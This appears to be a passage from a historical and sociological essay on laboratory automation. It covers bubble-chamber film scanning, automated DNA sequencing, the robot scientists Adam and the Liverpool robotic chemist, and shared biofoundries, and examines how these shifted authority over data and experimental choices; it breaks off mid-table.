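This only partly supports Alvarez's confidence in human readers. Many of the tracks had a gap of a few millimetres in the middle, and the physicists had ignored these because nobody had seen one before. They had assumed without thinking that the two halves were unrelated. A scanner with a fixed list of events might have missed even more. So the discovery may have depended as much on the readers' freedom to follow up an oddity as on their eyesight.

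Lew Kowarski, the head of CERN's Data Handling Division, wanted machines to take over more of the work. Around 1960 he described the trend as removing people from it one function at a time. Powell wrote in *The Analysis of Track Chamber Photographs Using Flying Spot Digitizers* (1966) that the aim was to reduce human intervention as far as possible. One reason was the volume of film, since CERN's three bubble chambers were producing over 300,000 photographs a week by the end of 1965. Powell also expected machines to be faster and more accurate than operators. Physicists who preferred electronic counters to photographs did not want to rely on "fallible human scanners", according to *The cloud men vs the counters*, a Times Higher Education review of Galison's book.

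Powell and the American physicist Paul Hough began work on CERN's machine in 1959, with Kowarski's encouragement. The machine swept a small spot of light across each picture about 1,500 times and sent the position of every dark point to a computer. A program looked for patterns among the points. An operator supplied any human help the program needed beforehand, so the machine never had to wait for a person.

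The two laboratories were more alike in practice than in their aims. Without human readers, CERN's machines selected and measured events in 356,000 pictures from three experiments that used spark chambers, simpler detectors that show a particle's path as a row of sparks. Bubble-chamber pictures were too cluttered for this. An operator had to find each event at a table called "Milady" and mark three rough points on every track. The program then used only the dark points near the curve through those three.

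Berkeley also had supporters of full automation. While working there, Grasselli proposed a system that people could monitor but would not need to. He calculated that full use of the 72-inch chamber would require analysing at least a million events a year, while the existing system could manage 20,000.

Automation could also reduce the authority of people who remained in the process. Humphrey and Rosenfeld describe a cheaper Berkeley machine on which the operator found an event and moved a small aperture along its tracks. A computer guided her through the procedure with brief typed comments and directed her to correct some of her mistakes. She still decided where the event was, but had less say over how to measure it.

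Powell compared the CERN machines with people on several thousand spark-chamber pictures, and they agreed on which to keep about 92% of the time. Powell considered most of the disagreements legitimate, for example when a spark was too faint for the machine to detect reliably. That judgment is reasonable if faint sparks occur at random, but missing them would be a serious fault in an experiment looking for something that tends to produce them.

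For bubble chambers, he compared 691 events that staff had measured both by hand and with the new machine. The results differed for 23. He attributed 11 of the differences to the new machine and 7 to the hand measurements, and could not explain the other 5. These numbers are too small to show which method was more reliable, but they suggest that the machine could match people at measuring events that a person had already found.

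Powell's machine was less suited to finding something unexpected. He writes that if a reference mark lay just outside the area the program was set to search, the computer would report that it had found nothing. The machine therefore did little to answer Alvarez's point about scanning, though it strengthened the case for automatic measurement.

Both laboratories kept employing scanners for years. Berkeley's fastest measuring machine, the Spiral Reader, recorded the tracks around an event in a spiral sweep, and two of these machines measured 1.25 million events in a year. Yet Alvarez's group had an "army of scanners" in the same period, according to the CERN Courier. CERN's two-metre chamber produced more than 40 million photographs in 12 years from 1965, according to CERN's *Bubble chamber photo from 1961*. In 1974, staff there were still making some preliminary measurements by hand. *ERASME*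 (Jank, 1974) described a new system that combined scanning and measuring, which had usually been separate steps. Electronic detectors later replaced bubble chambers, before a machine had fully taken over reading the photographs.

### Reading DNA by machine

Molecular biologists also read their data by eye at first. In the method that Frederick Sanger's group published in 1977, a biologist makes many partial copies of a stretch of DNA, each ending at a known letter. She sorts the copies by length on a gel, much as Knorr Cetina's biologists sorted their fragments. The copies show up on X-ray film as four columns of bands, one for each letter (A, C, G and T), and she reads the sequence from the shortest copy to the longest.

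In 1986, Leroy Hood's group at the California Institute of Technology replaced the radioactive labels with four coloured dyes. A laser made the dyes glow as the copies passed a detector, and a computer turned the colours into letters. Applied Biosystems soon sold a machine that worked this way. It detected the bands and did most of the reading, while people still prepared the DNA, poured the gels and loaded the samples. Other machines took over parts of this manual work during the 1990s.

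Peter Keating, Camille Limoges and Alberto Cambrosio studied automation in molecular genetics in "The Automated Laboratory" (1999). Its subtitle, "The Generation and Replication of Work in Molecular Genetics", draws attention to the work that automation creates.

The columns on a sequencing gel could drift, so technicians had to check that the software had not confused neighbouring columns. Each run read only several hundred letters of DNA, so programmers had to write software to assemble thousands of overlapping pieces. Staff called finishers then looked for gaps and doubtful letters, and ordered extra reactions to resolve them. A finisher might have less training in biology than the scientist who wanted the sequence, but she made many of the detailed judgements about whether it was right.

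Software soon guided these judgements as well. In 1998 Brent Ewing and Phil Green, at the University of Washington, published accounts of phred, a program that gives every letter a quality score:

$$Q = -10 \log_{10} P$$

Here $P$ is the estimated probability that the letter is wrong. A score of 20 means one chance in 100, and a score of 30 means one in 1,000. A finisher could therefore concentrate on the letters with low scores. The leaders of the international Human Genome Project also set a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters for finished sequence. The finisher still examined the evidence, but their standard determined when she could stop.

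The maker of a machine could also claim authority over how its data were read. John Sulston, a leader of the British sequencing effort, recounts one such dispute in *The Common Thread* (2002), which he wrote with Georgina Ferry. Applied Biosystems did not disclose the format its machine used to store the raw signals. Sulston did not want his group to depend on a company to process its data, so he worked out the format himself. The biologists could then analyse the signals with their own software. Until then, although they had bought the machine and ran it every day, they had limited means of questioning how it turned colours into letters.

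Large genome centres also changed who controlled the finished sequence. Hilgartner's *Reordering Life* (2017) traces struggles through the Human Genome Project over "knowledge control regimes", meaning arrangements that give particular people rights and duties over knowledge. A review of the book contrasts the centres with ordinary "cottage industry" laboratories and stresses that the centres brought a different way of sharing and controlling knowledge as well as economies of scale.

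A biologist in a small laboratory could usually keep a sequence to herself until her paper was ready. But in 1996, the leaders of the main publicly funded centres met in Bermuda and agreed to release longer stretches of sequence within 24 hours. A scientist at one of these centres might supervise the machines and understand the data better than anyone, but she could no longer decide when outsiders saw it.

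### When people could look again

Physicists and geneticists could let machines read their data without giving up authority over it if they kept the original evidence. Grasselli did not want his program to erase information about tracks permanently, because that would make a "second look" impossible. Humphrey and Rosenfeld expected even a fully automatic system to need a few ordinary scanning tables, since people would sometimes want to see the film. Geneticists who kept the raw signals could run them through better software years later.

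This safeguard helped some people more than others. A physicist who doubted a result could have the film scanned again, but a scanner who doubted the instructions would have had to persuade a physicist. Sulston could bypass a company's software only because he had the skill to decode its files. In both fields, the people who could change the rules for reading data or order a new reading held most of the authority, and they were often not the people who looked at the data every day.

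The safeguard also depends on having a record to reread. Many of the electronic detectors that replaced bubble chambers use fast circuits to select which collisions to record, and nobody can go back to a collision that the circuits discarded. Similarly, if an algorithm that chooses experiments passes over a promising one, a sceptical scientist has no record to check. She has to get time on the robot and run the experiment to find out what it would have shown.

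## Adam and the Liverpool mobile robot: machines that choose the next experiment

Physicists and geneticists let machines read their results but went on choosing the experiments themselves. In the early 2000s a group led by Ross King at the University of Wales, Aberystwyth, began to hand over that choice as well, to a robot called Adam that studied the genes of baker's yeast. In 2020 chemists at the University of Liverpool did the same with a mobile robot that was looking for better catalysts. To choose the next experiment, Adam's software started from a model of what biologists already knew about yeast, while the Liverpool software started from the measurements that the robot had just made.

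### A first attempt with one pathway

King's group described a forerunner of Adam in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004). It studied a single chain of chemical reactions that yeast uses to make certain amino acids. Each reaction needs an enzyme, a protein that speeds it up and that the cell makes from the instructions in a gene. The system had to work out which gene carried the instructions for which enzyme by testing whether strains that lacked one gene would grow when given particular nutrients.

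Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison describe how the program picked an experiment. While more than one hypothesis remained, it worked out what each hypothesis predicted for each candidate experiment. For each candidate, it then estimated what the investigation would cost if it ran that experiment next, and it ran the one with the lowest estimate.

Suppose four hypotheses remain about a missing gene. If all four predict that the strain will grow on a cheap nutrient, growth there eliminates none of them. If two predict growth on a more expensive nutrient and two do not, testing that nutrient will halve the list whatever the result. Paying more for one experiment can therefore make the whole investigation cheaper. In the group's tests, choosing experiments this way cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.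 It was also competitive with people's choices.

King's comment to the press appeared in two versions that give very different impressions of who was in charge. In Innovations Report's *World’s first “robot scientist” proves a major success in the lab* (2004), he said that his team had let the robot design the experiments and interpret the data "under our supervision". In Process Engineering's *Robot baker* (2004), he said that they had "handed control of the experiment over to the robot" and that neither task involved any human intellectual input. Both can be true, since a team can watch a machine closely without changing any of its choices.

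### From a gap in the model to a growth experiment

Adam followed at the end of 2005. Its job was to find the genes for what the team called locally orphan enzymes, which biologists believe yeast has but cannot yet match to a gene. The software had a model of yeast's chemistry covering about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals, written as logical statements that a program could draw conclusions from. It also had KEGG, a public database of genes and enzymes from many organisms.

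The team explains the method in the *Supporting Online Material* for its 2009 paper. Adam's program listed the reactions in the model that had no known gene and worked out which of them yeast would need in order to grow normally. It then searched the database for genes in other organisms that encode the same class of enzyme. One of the enzymes helps yeast make lysine, an amino acid. Biologists had studied this enzyme since the 1950s without settling which genes encode it. The program's search for it found only one gene, from the rat.

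The program next searched for yeast genes similar in sequence to the rat gene and found three. For each one, it formed the hypothesis that the gene encodes the enzyme. Logicians call this step abduction, which means inferring a fact because it would explain what is already known. Here, descent from a common ancestral gene would explain why the yeast and rat genes look alike.

A hypothesis about a gene also had to predict something that the robot could measure. A yeast strain that lacks the gene for an enzyme should respond differently from ordinary yeast to extra doses of a chemical near the missing reaction. So the program searched the model for chemicals within two reactions of the enzyme and checked which ones the laboratory had in stock. For the lysine enzyme, there were three.

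The robot then grew both strains with and without the chemical. It used 24 wells of a 96-well plate for each of the four combinations, and the program scattered each combination's wells across the plate in case conditions varied. Cloudier wells contain more yeast, so repeated readings of cloudiness gave a growth curve for every well. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, report that Adam could set up to 1,000 experiments a day and that a typical one ran for four days.

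If growth were a single number $G$, the software would be looking at this quantity:

$$D = (G_{\text{deletion, fed}} - G_{\text{deletion}}) - (G_{\text{ordinary, fed}} - G_{\text{ordinary}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the chemical on the strain without the gene, and the second is its effect on ordinary yeast. If $D$ is close to zero, the chemical affected both strains alike and the hypothesis gains no support. Adam's software actually compared several features of the curves, such as how fast the yeast grew and how long it took to start. A machine-learning method then assessed whether the two effects were reliably different.

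Finally, the software marked the hypothesis as confirmed or refuted. Sparkes and colleagues write that the team's system used such results to update the model, and that the cycle could then begin again. According to King's 2026 survey, Adam also revised the probabilities it assigned to competing hypotheses, and made its discoveries through such cycles.

However, the supplement describes the demonstration of repeated cycles separately from the search for new knowledge. In the demonstration, Adam repeated the 2004 task, on a pathway that biologists already understood, and did slightly better than its forerunner. In the search for unknown genes, the program derived its experiments from the model and the list of chemicals in stock. So the evidence that Adam found something new comes largely from different experiments than the evidence that it could use its own results to decide what to test next.

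### Twenty hypotheses and the people who checked them

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes. The growth experiments supported 18 of them at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Other researchers already had good evidence for five of these, and one was probably wrong, which leaves 12 new findings. People searching the literature also found support for one of the two hypotheses that missed the threshold.

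The program had treated the known genes as unknown because its database was incomplete. The team regards these genes as a useful check, since Adam reached the right answers without being given them. That is reasonable, but a yeast specialist might have recognised some of the genes at once and used the robot to study others.

Growth is indirect evidence of what a gene does, so members of the team purified the proteins made from the three lysine genes and tested them by hand. All three behaved as Adam's hypotheses predicted. KEGG already listed one of the three, so the direct tests covered only two of the 12 new findings. The team also built strains that lacked two of the genes at once. The results fitted the hypotheses, but the team concluded only that one of the new genes "probably" encodes the enzyme.

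The likely mistake was about a gene called BCY1. Adam's program proposed that it encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine, and correctly predicted that 11 chemicals would affect a strain without it. But biologists already had good evidence that BCY1 helps to regulate other enzymes, which may be enough to explain the results. Adam's model could not represent regulation, so more growth experiments of the same kind would probably have strengthened the wrong conclusion. People found the problem by reading the literature and published it as a likely error, noting that the gene might do both jobs.

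This fits the view of Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, who said in Times Higher Education's *Should we make way for the robots and leave the lab?* that a technology's creator is responsible for its flaws. Adam's creators could also explain the flaw, because they had decided what went into the model.

The researchers made many other decisions before Adam ran. According to the University of Cambridge, the biologists Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir helped build the model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth liquids and conditions. Sparkes and colleagues explain that the team corrected by hand any conflicts it noticed in the model, and only then let the program generate hypotheses. A technician restocked the robot and stayed nearby in case it broke down.

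An outside company, Caliper Life Sciences, wrote the software that controlled Adam's machinery and did not release its source code. The team published records of Adam's reasoning down to individual repeats of an experiment, but outsiders could not examine as closely how the software turned Adam's plans into movements. Sulston's group had a similar problem when it could not at first read the files from its sequencing machines.

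### Normal science and revolutions

The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams objected in a letter to *Science* in June 2009, responding to Adam and to a separate Cornell program that had derived laws of motion from measurements of a swinging pendulum. They used the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, in which researchers solve problems within an accepted framework, and scientific revolutions, which replace the framework. Even if machines contributed to normal science, they wrote, "we see no mechanism by which they could create a ...". Communications of the ACM quotes this line and reports that Abrahams later said he had seen nothing to change his mind.

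The Aberystwyth team and its collaborators replied in August in *Make way for robot scientists* (Byrne, Liakata and colleagues, 2009). They agreed that nobody could currently automate revolutionary science, and pointed out that they had called Adam's results modest. But they thought the critics were dismissing the vast bulk of science as unimportant. They also argued that a mechanism could exist even if some people cannot imagine one. Chess programs had improved gradually to world-championship level, and the team expected a similar continuum in science, from Adam through most human scientists to Darwin and Newton. They added that people and machines together might achieve revolutions that neither could alone.

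The comparison with chess is the weakest part of the reply. A chess program wins or loses, so its programmers can tell whether a change has improved it. They have no comparable test for whether a new scientific question was worth asking, and researchers may argue about that for years. This is a reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't prove that machines can never choose worthwhile questions. King told Communications of the ACM that Adam held more facts than any person but lacked a deep understanding of biology. He is much more confident in his 2026 survey, which describes progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 as ahead of schedule, though he has spent his career on this work.

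Scientific revolutions matter less for authority in an ordinary laboratory. Most experiments are normal science, so a machine that chose them would already make many of the decisions bench scientists now make.

Other critics told the team that "laboratory assistant" would be a better name than "robot scientist". Sparkes and colleagues conceded that their machines were not independent workers, but answered that assistants do not generally form hypotheses or decide how to test them. Their answer assumes that the job title accurately describes the work. Denis Papin was officially Boyle's assistant, yet he wrote much of the text about the later air-pump experiments.

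Sparkes and colleagues also discuss the complaint that robots leave no room for lucky discoveries. They suggest that such luck usually means nobody analysed all the possible outcomes beforehand, and they expect richer models to help. The muon tracks at Berkeley, which were not on the physicists' list, show how difficult that analysis would be. Sparkes's team accepts that people are better at noticing physical faults, such as a flawed or misplaced plastic plate.

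### Eve and Genesis

King's group started up a second robot, Eve, in early 2009 to look for drugs. Drug searches usually test every compound in a collection. The group planned for Eve to test compounds from a library of 14,400 only until enough of them showed an effect. After retesting these hits, the program would look for links between their chemical structures and their effects, and use those links to pick the next compounds. The group reported results in 2015. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* singles out an anticancer compound with possible activity against malaria, while *Automating the practice of science* describes Eve's most significant finding as being that triclosan, an ingredient of many toothpastes, may work against the disease.

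King now calls Adam the ancestor of "AI scientists" and Eve the ancestor of self-driving laboratories. The claim about Eve is harder to defend, because chemists had been optimising reactions in closed loops since the 1980s. His more recent project, Genesis, again uses yeast. Its designers intend it to run about a thousand hypothesis-led experimental cycles a day in parallel, in very small vessels, each controlled separately by a computer.

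### The Liverpool robot and its ten variables

In the Liverpool project, the chemists set the goal of finding a better photocatalyst, a material that uses light to produce hydrogen from water. Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020), in *A mobile robotic chemist*, had a mobile robot weigh out solids, add liquids, expose the samples to light and measure the hydrogen, using equipment around a laboratory. It performed 688 experiments in eight days, with ten variables to adjust, and found mixtures six times more active than those it started from. Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst* reports that the robot worked for 172 of the 192 hours.

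Benjamin Burger, the doctoral student who built and programmed the Liverpool robot, wrote in his thesis that he aimed "to automate the researcher completely during the experiment". This aim did not cover the extensive work needed beforehand. ChemistryViews reports that the team had screened 30 candidates before the autonomous search began and spent about two years setting up the workflow. Burger told Lab Online that the hardest part was making the system robust, because the robot had to perform thousands of delicate movements over several days with very few failures.

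The chemists also chose the ingredients. According to Nanowerk's *Meet the robot chemist that can perform its own experiments*, the robot selected experiments "when given hypotheses to test". The chemists suspected that certain additives might help, and the algorithm could increase, reduce or leave out each one. They also defined success as producing more hydrogen. A search for the cheapest mixture, or for one that still worked after a year, could have led to a different result.

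This left 98.4 million possible mixtures, according to lecture slides from GPSS, a summer school on the statistical methods behind such searches. The robot tried about 0.0007% of them, so the result depended heavily on how the algorithm chose which ones to try.

### Choosing between a safe bet and an uncertain one

The algorithm used Bayesian optimisation, the method from the colour-mixing example. To decide what to try next, it has to combine each mixture's predicted result with the uncertainty of that prediction. One common rule gives each candidate a score and picks the highest:

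$$\text{score} = \text{predicted value} + k \times \text{uncertainty}$$

Suppose the algorithm is comparing two mixtures. Mixture A resembles several that the robot has already tested, so the algorithm predicts a good result with little uncertainty. Mixture B is less similar to the tested mixtures. Its predicted result is lower, but the prediction could be far off.

| Mixture | Predicted value | Uncertainty | Score with $k = 0.25$ | Score with $k = 1$ |
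|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10.25 | 11 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 9 | 12 |

With $k = 0.25$ the algorithm picks A, and with $k = 1$ it picks B. The two tie at $k = 2/3$, where $10 + k = 8 + 4k$. The data are the same in both cases, so whoever set $k$ determined which one the algorithm picked.

Neither setting is always best. A chemist with time for one last experiment would probably want A, because it is likely to be good. With a week left, she might prefer B, because even a disappointing result would improve the predictions for similar mixtures. A low $k$ can leave the robot making small improvements to a mediocre mixture, while a high $k$ can keep it trying odd mixtures long after it has found a good one.

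The uncertainties also depend on human assumptions. Programs of this kind usually assume that similar mixtures give similar results, and the programmer has to either specify how quickly that similarity fades or let the program estimate it. If the programmer assumes that it fades slowly, one good measurement lowers the algorithm's uncertainty about many neighbouring mixtures, so it is less likely to test them.

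The Liverpool algorithm chose experiments in batches instead of waiting for each result. This suits a robot that can prepare many samples together, but the top-scoring mixtures may be nearly identical and provide much the same information. One solution is to use several values of $k$ within a batch, so that it includes both A and B.

Burger and colleagues measured the sixfold improvement against their own starting mixtures, not against the best catalyst known. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) sensibly proposes that results from a self-driving laboratory can show that it optimised something under specified conditions, but do not by themselves establish a general mechanism or a material ready for use. The Liverpool algorithm increased the ingredients that helped and dropped the rest, but a chemist would still have to explain why those ingredients helped.

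It is also unclear how much time the robot saved. The researchers estimated that a similar investigation by hand might take months, less than the two years of preparation. They expected to adapt their procedures to other problems much faster, so the time saved depends on how often the robot gets a new task.

### Reactions without a single number to maximise

The 2020 robot worked on one type of reaction and relied on one kind of measurement, as Chemistry World points out. Much of chemistry is harder to score. When chemists mix substances to see what forms, they may get the expected product, several products or something unfamiliar, and no single number ranks these outcomes.

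In 2024 the Liverpool group, led by Andrew Cooper, published a system for this kind of exploratory synthesis. Two mobile robots carried samples between a mass spectrometer, which weighed the molecules, and a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) instrument, which used a strong magnetic field and radio waves to show how their atoms were arranged. The group tested the system on three chemical problems.

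Chemists decided in advance what would count as a promising result from each instrument. The software graded each of a reaction's two measurements as a pass or a fail, and a reaction generally had to pass both to go forward. The robots also repeated promising reactions to check that the results were reproducible.

In the University of Liverpool's *AI-driven mobile robots team up to tackle chemical synthesis*, a member of the team says that the software "made more or less the same decisions as a synthetic chemist", and did so almost instantly. This is useful evidence that the chemists had managed to write down their criteria, but weaker evidence that the software has a chemist's judgement, because chemists had supplied the rules. A harder test would be a product that breaks the rules but that an experienced chemist would want to keep.

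For example, if a reaction produces an unexpected molecule whose weight is not on the list, the software marks the reaction as failed and the robots move on. As with the bubble-chamber film, a chemist can re-examine the result only if the system has stored the measurements.

Outsiders may not see how much the chemists had decided. One of the journal's referees, in the published *Peer Review File* (2024), described the earlier Liverpool robot as capable of "designing and performing" photocatalysis experiments. That description is fair only if designing means choosing the amounts, because the chemists had chosen the ingredients and the goal.

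The group has since moved towards industrial problems. In *A mobile robotic process chemist*, Brass, Veeramani and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to process chemistry, in which chemists look for ways to make a promising drug or pesticide molecule on a larger scale.

### What "the robot chose" means

"Adam chose the experiment" means that a program derived it from the model, the database and a set of rules. Nobody at Aberystwyth told it to test those three genes for the lysine enzyme. A patient biologist with the same database and rules would have arrived at the same three, and could have done so before the robot started work. The program also had a part in the earlier decision of which question to ask, because it proposed which gene might belong to which enzyme, but it could not have proposed any other kind of question.

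The chemists gave the Liverpool algorithm its question and ingredients, but no one could have listed its 688 experiments in advance, because later choices depended on earlier results. The chemists therefore gave up more control over the course of the search than Adam's builders did when they looked for new genes. The software in the 2024 system mainly decided which reactions to continue, using the chemists' rules.

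Bench scientists can also challenge Adam's choices more easily than the Liverpool algorithm's. A biologist who doubts one of Adam's hypotheses can trace it back to the rat gene and object that the resemblance is too weak. With the Liverpool algorithm, a chemist sees that one mixture scored 12 and another 11. She can question $k$ or the assumptions about similarity, but this requires statistics more than chemistry, so the person who wrote the algorithm has the advantage.

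Interviews at an Australian research agency suggest that this matters to scientists. Douglas (2025), in *Researchers' perceptions of automating scientific research*, analysed 16 interviews with people who use or build automated systems. The sample is small and comes from one organisation. The interviewees were hesitant to automate data analysis. Those who worked with laboratory robots attached different importance to explanations from those who used machine learning directly. Douglas attributes this difference to the fact that a robot carries out steps that researchers defined and can watch or look up, while the reasons behind a machine-learning result may be obscure. A robot that picks its own experiments combines both situations, because a chemist can watch every movement and still not know why it is making that mixture.

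Some of the most important human choices do not appear in the list of experiments. If the database had lacked its single rat entry, Adam's program would have had no hypotheses about the lysine enzyme, and no failed experiment would have alerted anyone to the gap. Similarly, if the Liverpool chemists had left out a useful additive, the robot would have reported the best mixture it could make without it. To discover either omission, a colleague would have to ask what options the machine had been given and know enough yeast biology or chemistry to notice what was missing.

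## Biofoundries: bench scientists and the staff who run the robots

Adam and the Liverpool robot each served a single research project, so the people who knew the science and the people who programmed the machine were working towards the same result. Many users usually share a biofoundry, which is a centralised, highly automated facility for engineering biological systems. Tian and Sterman (2026), in *Creativity in the BioFoundry*, put the number of biofoundries worldwide at about 40. Bench scientists bring their experiments, and often a separate automation team runs the robots.

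Biofoundries organise their work around the design-build-test-learn cycle. Suppose a biologist wants yeast to produce more of an orange pigment. She designs several versions of the relevant genes on a computer. To build them, somebody assembles the DNA and puts it into yeast cells. Testing means growing the new strains and measuring how much pigment each makes. She learns from the measurements which versions worked and designs the next set. In a biofoundry, robots do most of the building and testing, often while she is elsewhere. The cycle resembles the closed loop of a self-driving laboratory, but a person usually decides what to try next.

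Tian and Sterman interviewed three founders of biofoundries, two engineers and four users. They held video calls of about an hour, asked about moments of uncertainty, breakdown and decision, and looked for themes across the transcripts. Their findings therefore rest on what people said they do. Seven of the nine people worked in universities, so the commercial view comes from one chief executive and one engineer. Most of the nine were in the United States. A biofoundry research centre at the University of Illinois, where both authors work, supported the study.

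Two researchers in the UK also observed the work. Meckin (2019), in *Changing Infrastructural Practices*, observed synthetic biology (which tries to design organisms as engineers design machines) over two years, mainly at one centre with separate design, build and test teams. For his doctoral thesis, *Amphibious Researchers*, Mellingwood (2018) studied two university laboratories between October 2015 and April 2017. He calls them the Rhodes Lab, which had about ten years' experience with robots, and the Assemblers Lab, which was still installing its system and completed no live jobs on it during his visits. He spent months at a desk in the Rhodes Lab but could make only short visits to the Assemblers Lab, and he did eleven interviews across the two.

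### Why biologists share robots

A pipette costs £100 to £200 and a fully automatic system £100,000 to £1 million, according to *Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory* (Holland and Davies, 2020), written by an automation engineer and the head of a research laboratory. They explain that a factory manager can weigh a robot's price against the extra profit, but the head of a laboratory has no comparable way to show what a robot would add to her research. Grants rarely last more than five years, and applicants have to budget for large equipment before they know exactly which protocols they will need. The doctoral students and junior researchers who do the pipetting know best what to automate, but most of them will have left by the time a new system works.

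Biologists keep changing their protocols, and they buy whichever brand of plastic plate is cheap or available. A difference in plate size that a person would not notice by hand can make a robot's gripper fail. Some robots accept only their manufacturer's tips and plates, which ties a laboratory to that supplier's prices.

Cost is probably only part of the explanation. During a ten-week pilot study, Mellingwood learned that many organisations underused the liquid-handling robots they already had. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* offers the rule of thumb that success in the laboratory is 80% preparation, 15% documentation and 5% execution. Nobody measured these figures, but if they are roughly right, a robot that speeds up execution saves a typical biologist little time.

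A shared facility spreads the cost over many users and can keep the robots busier, but the scientists who need the results no longer control the robots that run their experiments.

### From the bench to the robot

Experiments usually start at the bench. The founder of a university biofoundry for crop science told Tian and Sterman that researchers have to get a protocol working by hand before anyone programs the robots to copy it. This makes sense because if a new protocol failed on its first robot run, nobody would know whether the biology or the program was at fault.

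Written protocols are rarely complete. The same founder said that a protocol should read like a computer program in plain words, but that people write down only what they need to remember. A biologist who always warms a bottle in her hands before opening it may never have written that down, and the robot will skip the step unless somebody learns of it by watching her work or asking the right question.

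Turning the protocol into machine steps also requires facts that bench scientists don't need. In Meckin's centre, the people who programmed the liquid handlers measured every type of plate with a caliper, because wells differ in depth, width and shape between manufacturers. An error of one millimetre in the height of a plate becomes a centimetre in a stack of ten, and the robot may then drive its pipettes into the plastic. A researcher who had used such plates by hand for years told Meckin that he now saw more complexity in them, and noted that they all come with lids.

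Translating a procedure for robots sometimes changes the experiment itself. Another founder, whose university biofoundry engineers proteins, described automating a common procedure for copying DNA. He recalculated the recipe and diluted the primers, the short pieces of DNA that the procedure needs, so that one machine could do the whole set-up instead of two.

Dilution is also useful when a robot cannot measure very small volumes. Suppose a biologist adds 0.5 microlitres of primer by hand, but the robot is unreliable below 5 microlitres. The amount of primer is its concentration $c$ multiplied by its volume $V$, so the amount stays the same if

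$$c_1 V_1 = c_2 V_2$$

An engineer can therefore dilute the primer tenfold and have the robot add 5 microlitres instead of 0.5. Somebody then has to take 4.5 microlitres of water out of the recipe, or everything else in the tube will be too dilute. If the recipe contains only 3 microlitres of water, the fix does not work. The engineer may know the robot's limit but not what the reaction can tolerate, and a biologist who knows the reaction may not have heard that the primer was diluted.

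Researchers may also change an experiment's design to suit the robot. According to Tian and Sterman, they sometimes chose an arrangement that needed less movement over the one they might have used at the bench. A purchasing officer who switches to cheaper pipette tips can also affect a result without knowing it. The crop-science founder said that brands of tip contain slightly different plasticisers (chemicals that soften plastic), and that after a change of brand, cells may stop growing or grow too well.

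### Who may change a volume or a waiting time

A biologist working at the bench can shake a tube for another minute if she sees clumps, but in a biofoundry she generally has to set the shaking time before the run starts. An engineer at a commercial biofoundry told Tian and Sterman that scientists cannot reach in partway through and turn a knob a little further. Users therefore try to imagine every possible fault before they submit the job. Some rehearse with food colouring, watch the robot's first few movements, or do the same experiment by hand in parallel.

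Labs can automate without this loss of control. Tian and Sterman recommend systems that let scientists pause a run and change it. But a pause in a busy facility may delay someone else's samples, so the facility manager would have to weigh one scientist's wish to inspect a run against another's booking.

Users may also find it hard to change a program between runs. Holland and Davies observe that researchers may lack the confidence, or even the authorisation, to open up an expensive machine and modify it. Researchers have a further reason to leave it alone if they share it with other users whom the current settings already suit. A biologist may accept a ten-minute wait that she would have shortened to six at the bench, because the facility has used ten minutes for years and nobody wants to test the change.

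Software can restrict these choices too. The chief executive in Tian and Sterman's sample, who runs a cloud biofoundry, offers customers drop-down menus and suggested values instead of code because, he says, scientists want the control that programming gives but find programming hard to learn. Users of other systems complained that simple screens hid what the machine was doing, and that an unsuitable setting they didn't know existed could spoil a run. A menu lets more biologists use the robot, but whoever chooses the suggested values makes a decision that many of those biologists will never examine.

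### Who watches the run

A robot that works overnight still needs people to look after it. Someone pipetting by hand corrects for a crooked tip in the rack without thinking. The robot in Meckin's centre would hit the edge of the tip, fail to pick it up, detect that it was missing and stop. The researchers learned to shake and tap each rack before loading it, and then check the tips by eye. They shared such habits through on-screen messages and picked them up by watching one another.

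They also called the robots "stupid". Meckin interprets this partly as a reminder that any mistake was their own, because the machine only did what they had told it to. In a shared facility, however, the remark does not identify who was at fault. A crooked tip could be the fault of the biologist who loaded the rack, the technician who trained her or the engineer who wrote no instruction about tapping.

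Mellingwood took a training session on the Rhodes Lab's liquid handler and found that the machine itself was a small part of what he needed to know. Two robotic arms moved plates between machines, and they might be unable to grip a plate that was slightly out of position. The trainer, a postdoctoral researcher he calls Rosalyn, taught the group to push every plate into the corner of its bed. Trainees had to learn what a correctly seated plate felt like. She also warned them that the light screens would stop the arms if someone reached in, but would not stop the liquid handler when it was working alone.

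Mellingwood calls people like Rosalyn "amphibious" because they understand both the "wet" behaviour of cells and the "dry" behaviour of computers and robots. The heads of both laboratories hired such people for this combination. Rosalyn's group often tested mixtures by hand, with single tubes and pipettes, before trusting the robot's results. An amphibious researcher can question both the biology and the program, which greatly reduces the difficulty of translating between two specialists. But the laboratory then depends on one person. Rosalyn did all the work that used the robotic arms, so the laboratory could have trouble running the full system if she left.

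Watching a robot does not always bring this kind of standing. An automation specialist told Mellingwood that he had seen people put on a white coat just to empty five-litre bottles of the machine's waste. He thought there was also room for small, slower robots that keep the user in what he called "mothering mode", looking through a viewer for bubbles and checking the samples. Others in the industry dismissed such machines as toys. These robots do less work per hour, but a biologist standing next to one can still notice a bad sample and decide what to do about it.

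### A heater at 42 °C and cooler cells

The protein-engineering founder gave Tian and Sterman an example of a fault that the robot's records would probably miss. He needs to heat bacteria to 42 °C, a temperature biologists often use to get bacteria to take up new DNA. At the bench he puts the plate in a water bath, where the water touches the bottom of every well. The robot sets the plate on a metal heater. The plate and heater come from different companies and don't fit together exactly, so there may be an air gap between them, and air conducts heat much less well than water or metal.

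A simple model shows how much this could matter. If the heater stays at temperature $T_h$ and the cells start at $T_0$, their temperature after time $t$ is roughly

$$T(t) = T_h - (T_h - T_0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is larger if heat reaches the cells more slowly. Suppose that the cells start at 4 °C and the program heats them for 45 seconds. The values of $\tau$ here are invented for illustration.

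| Contact between plate and heater | $\tau$ | Heater reading | Cells after 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
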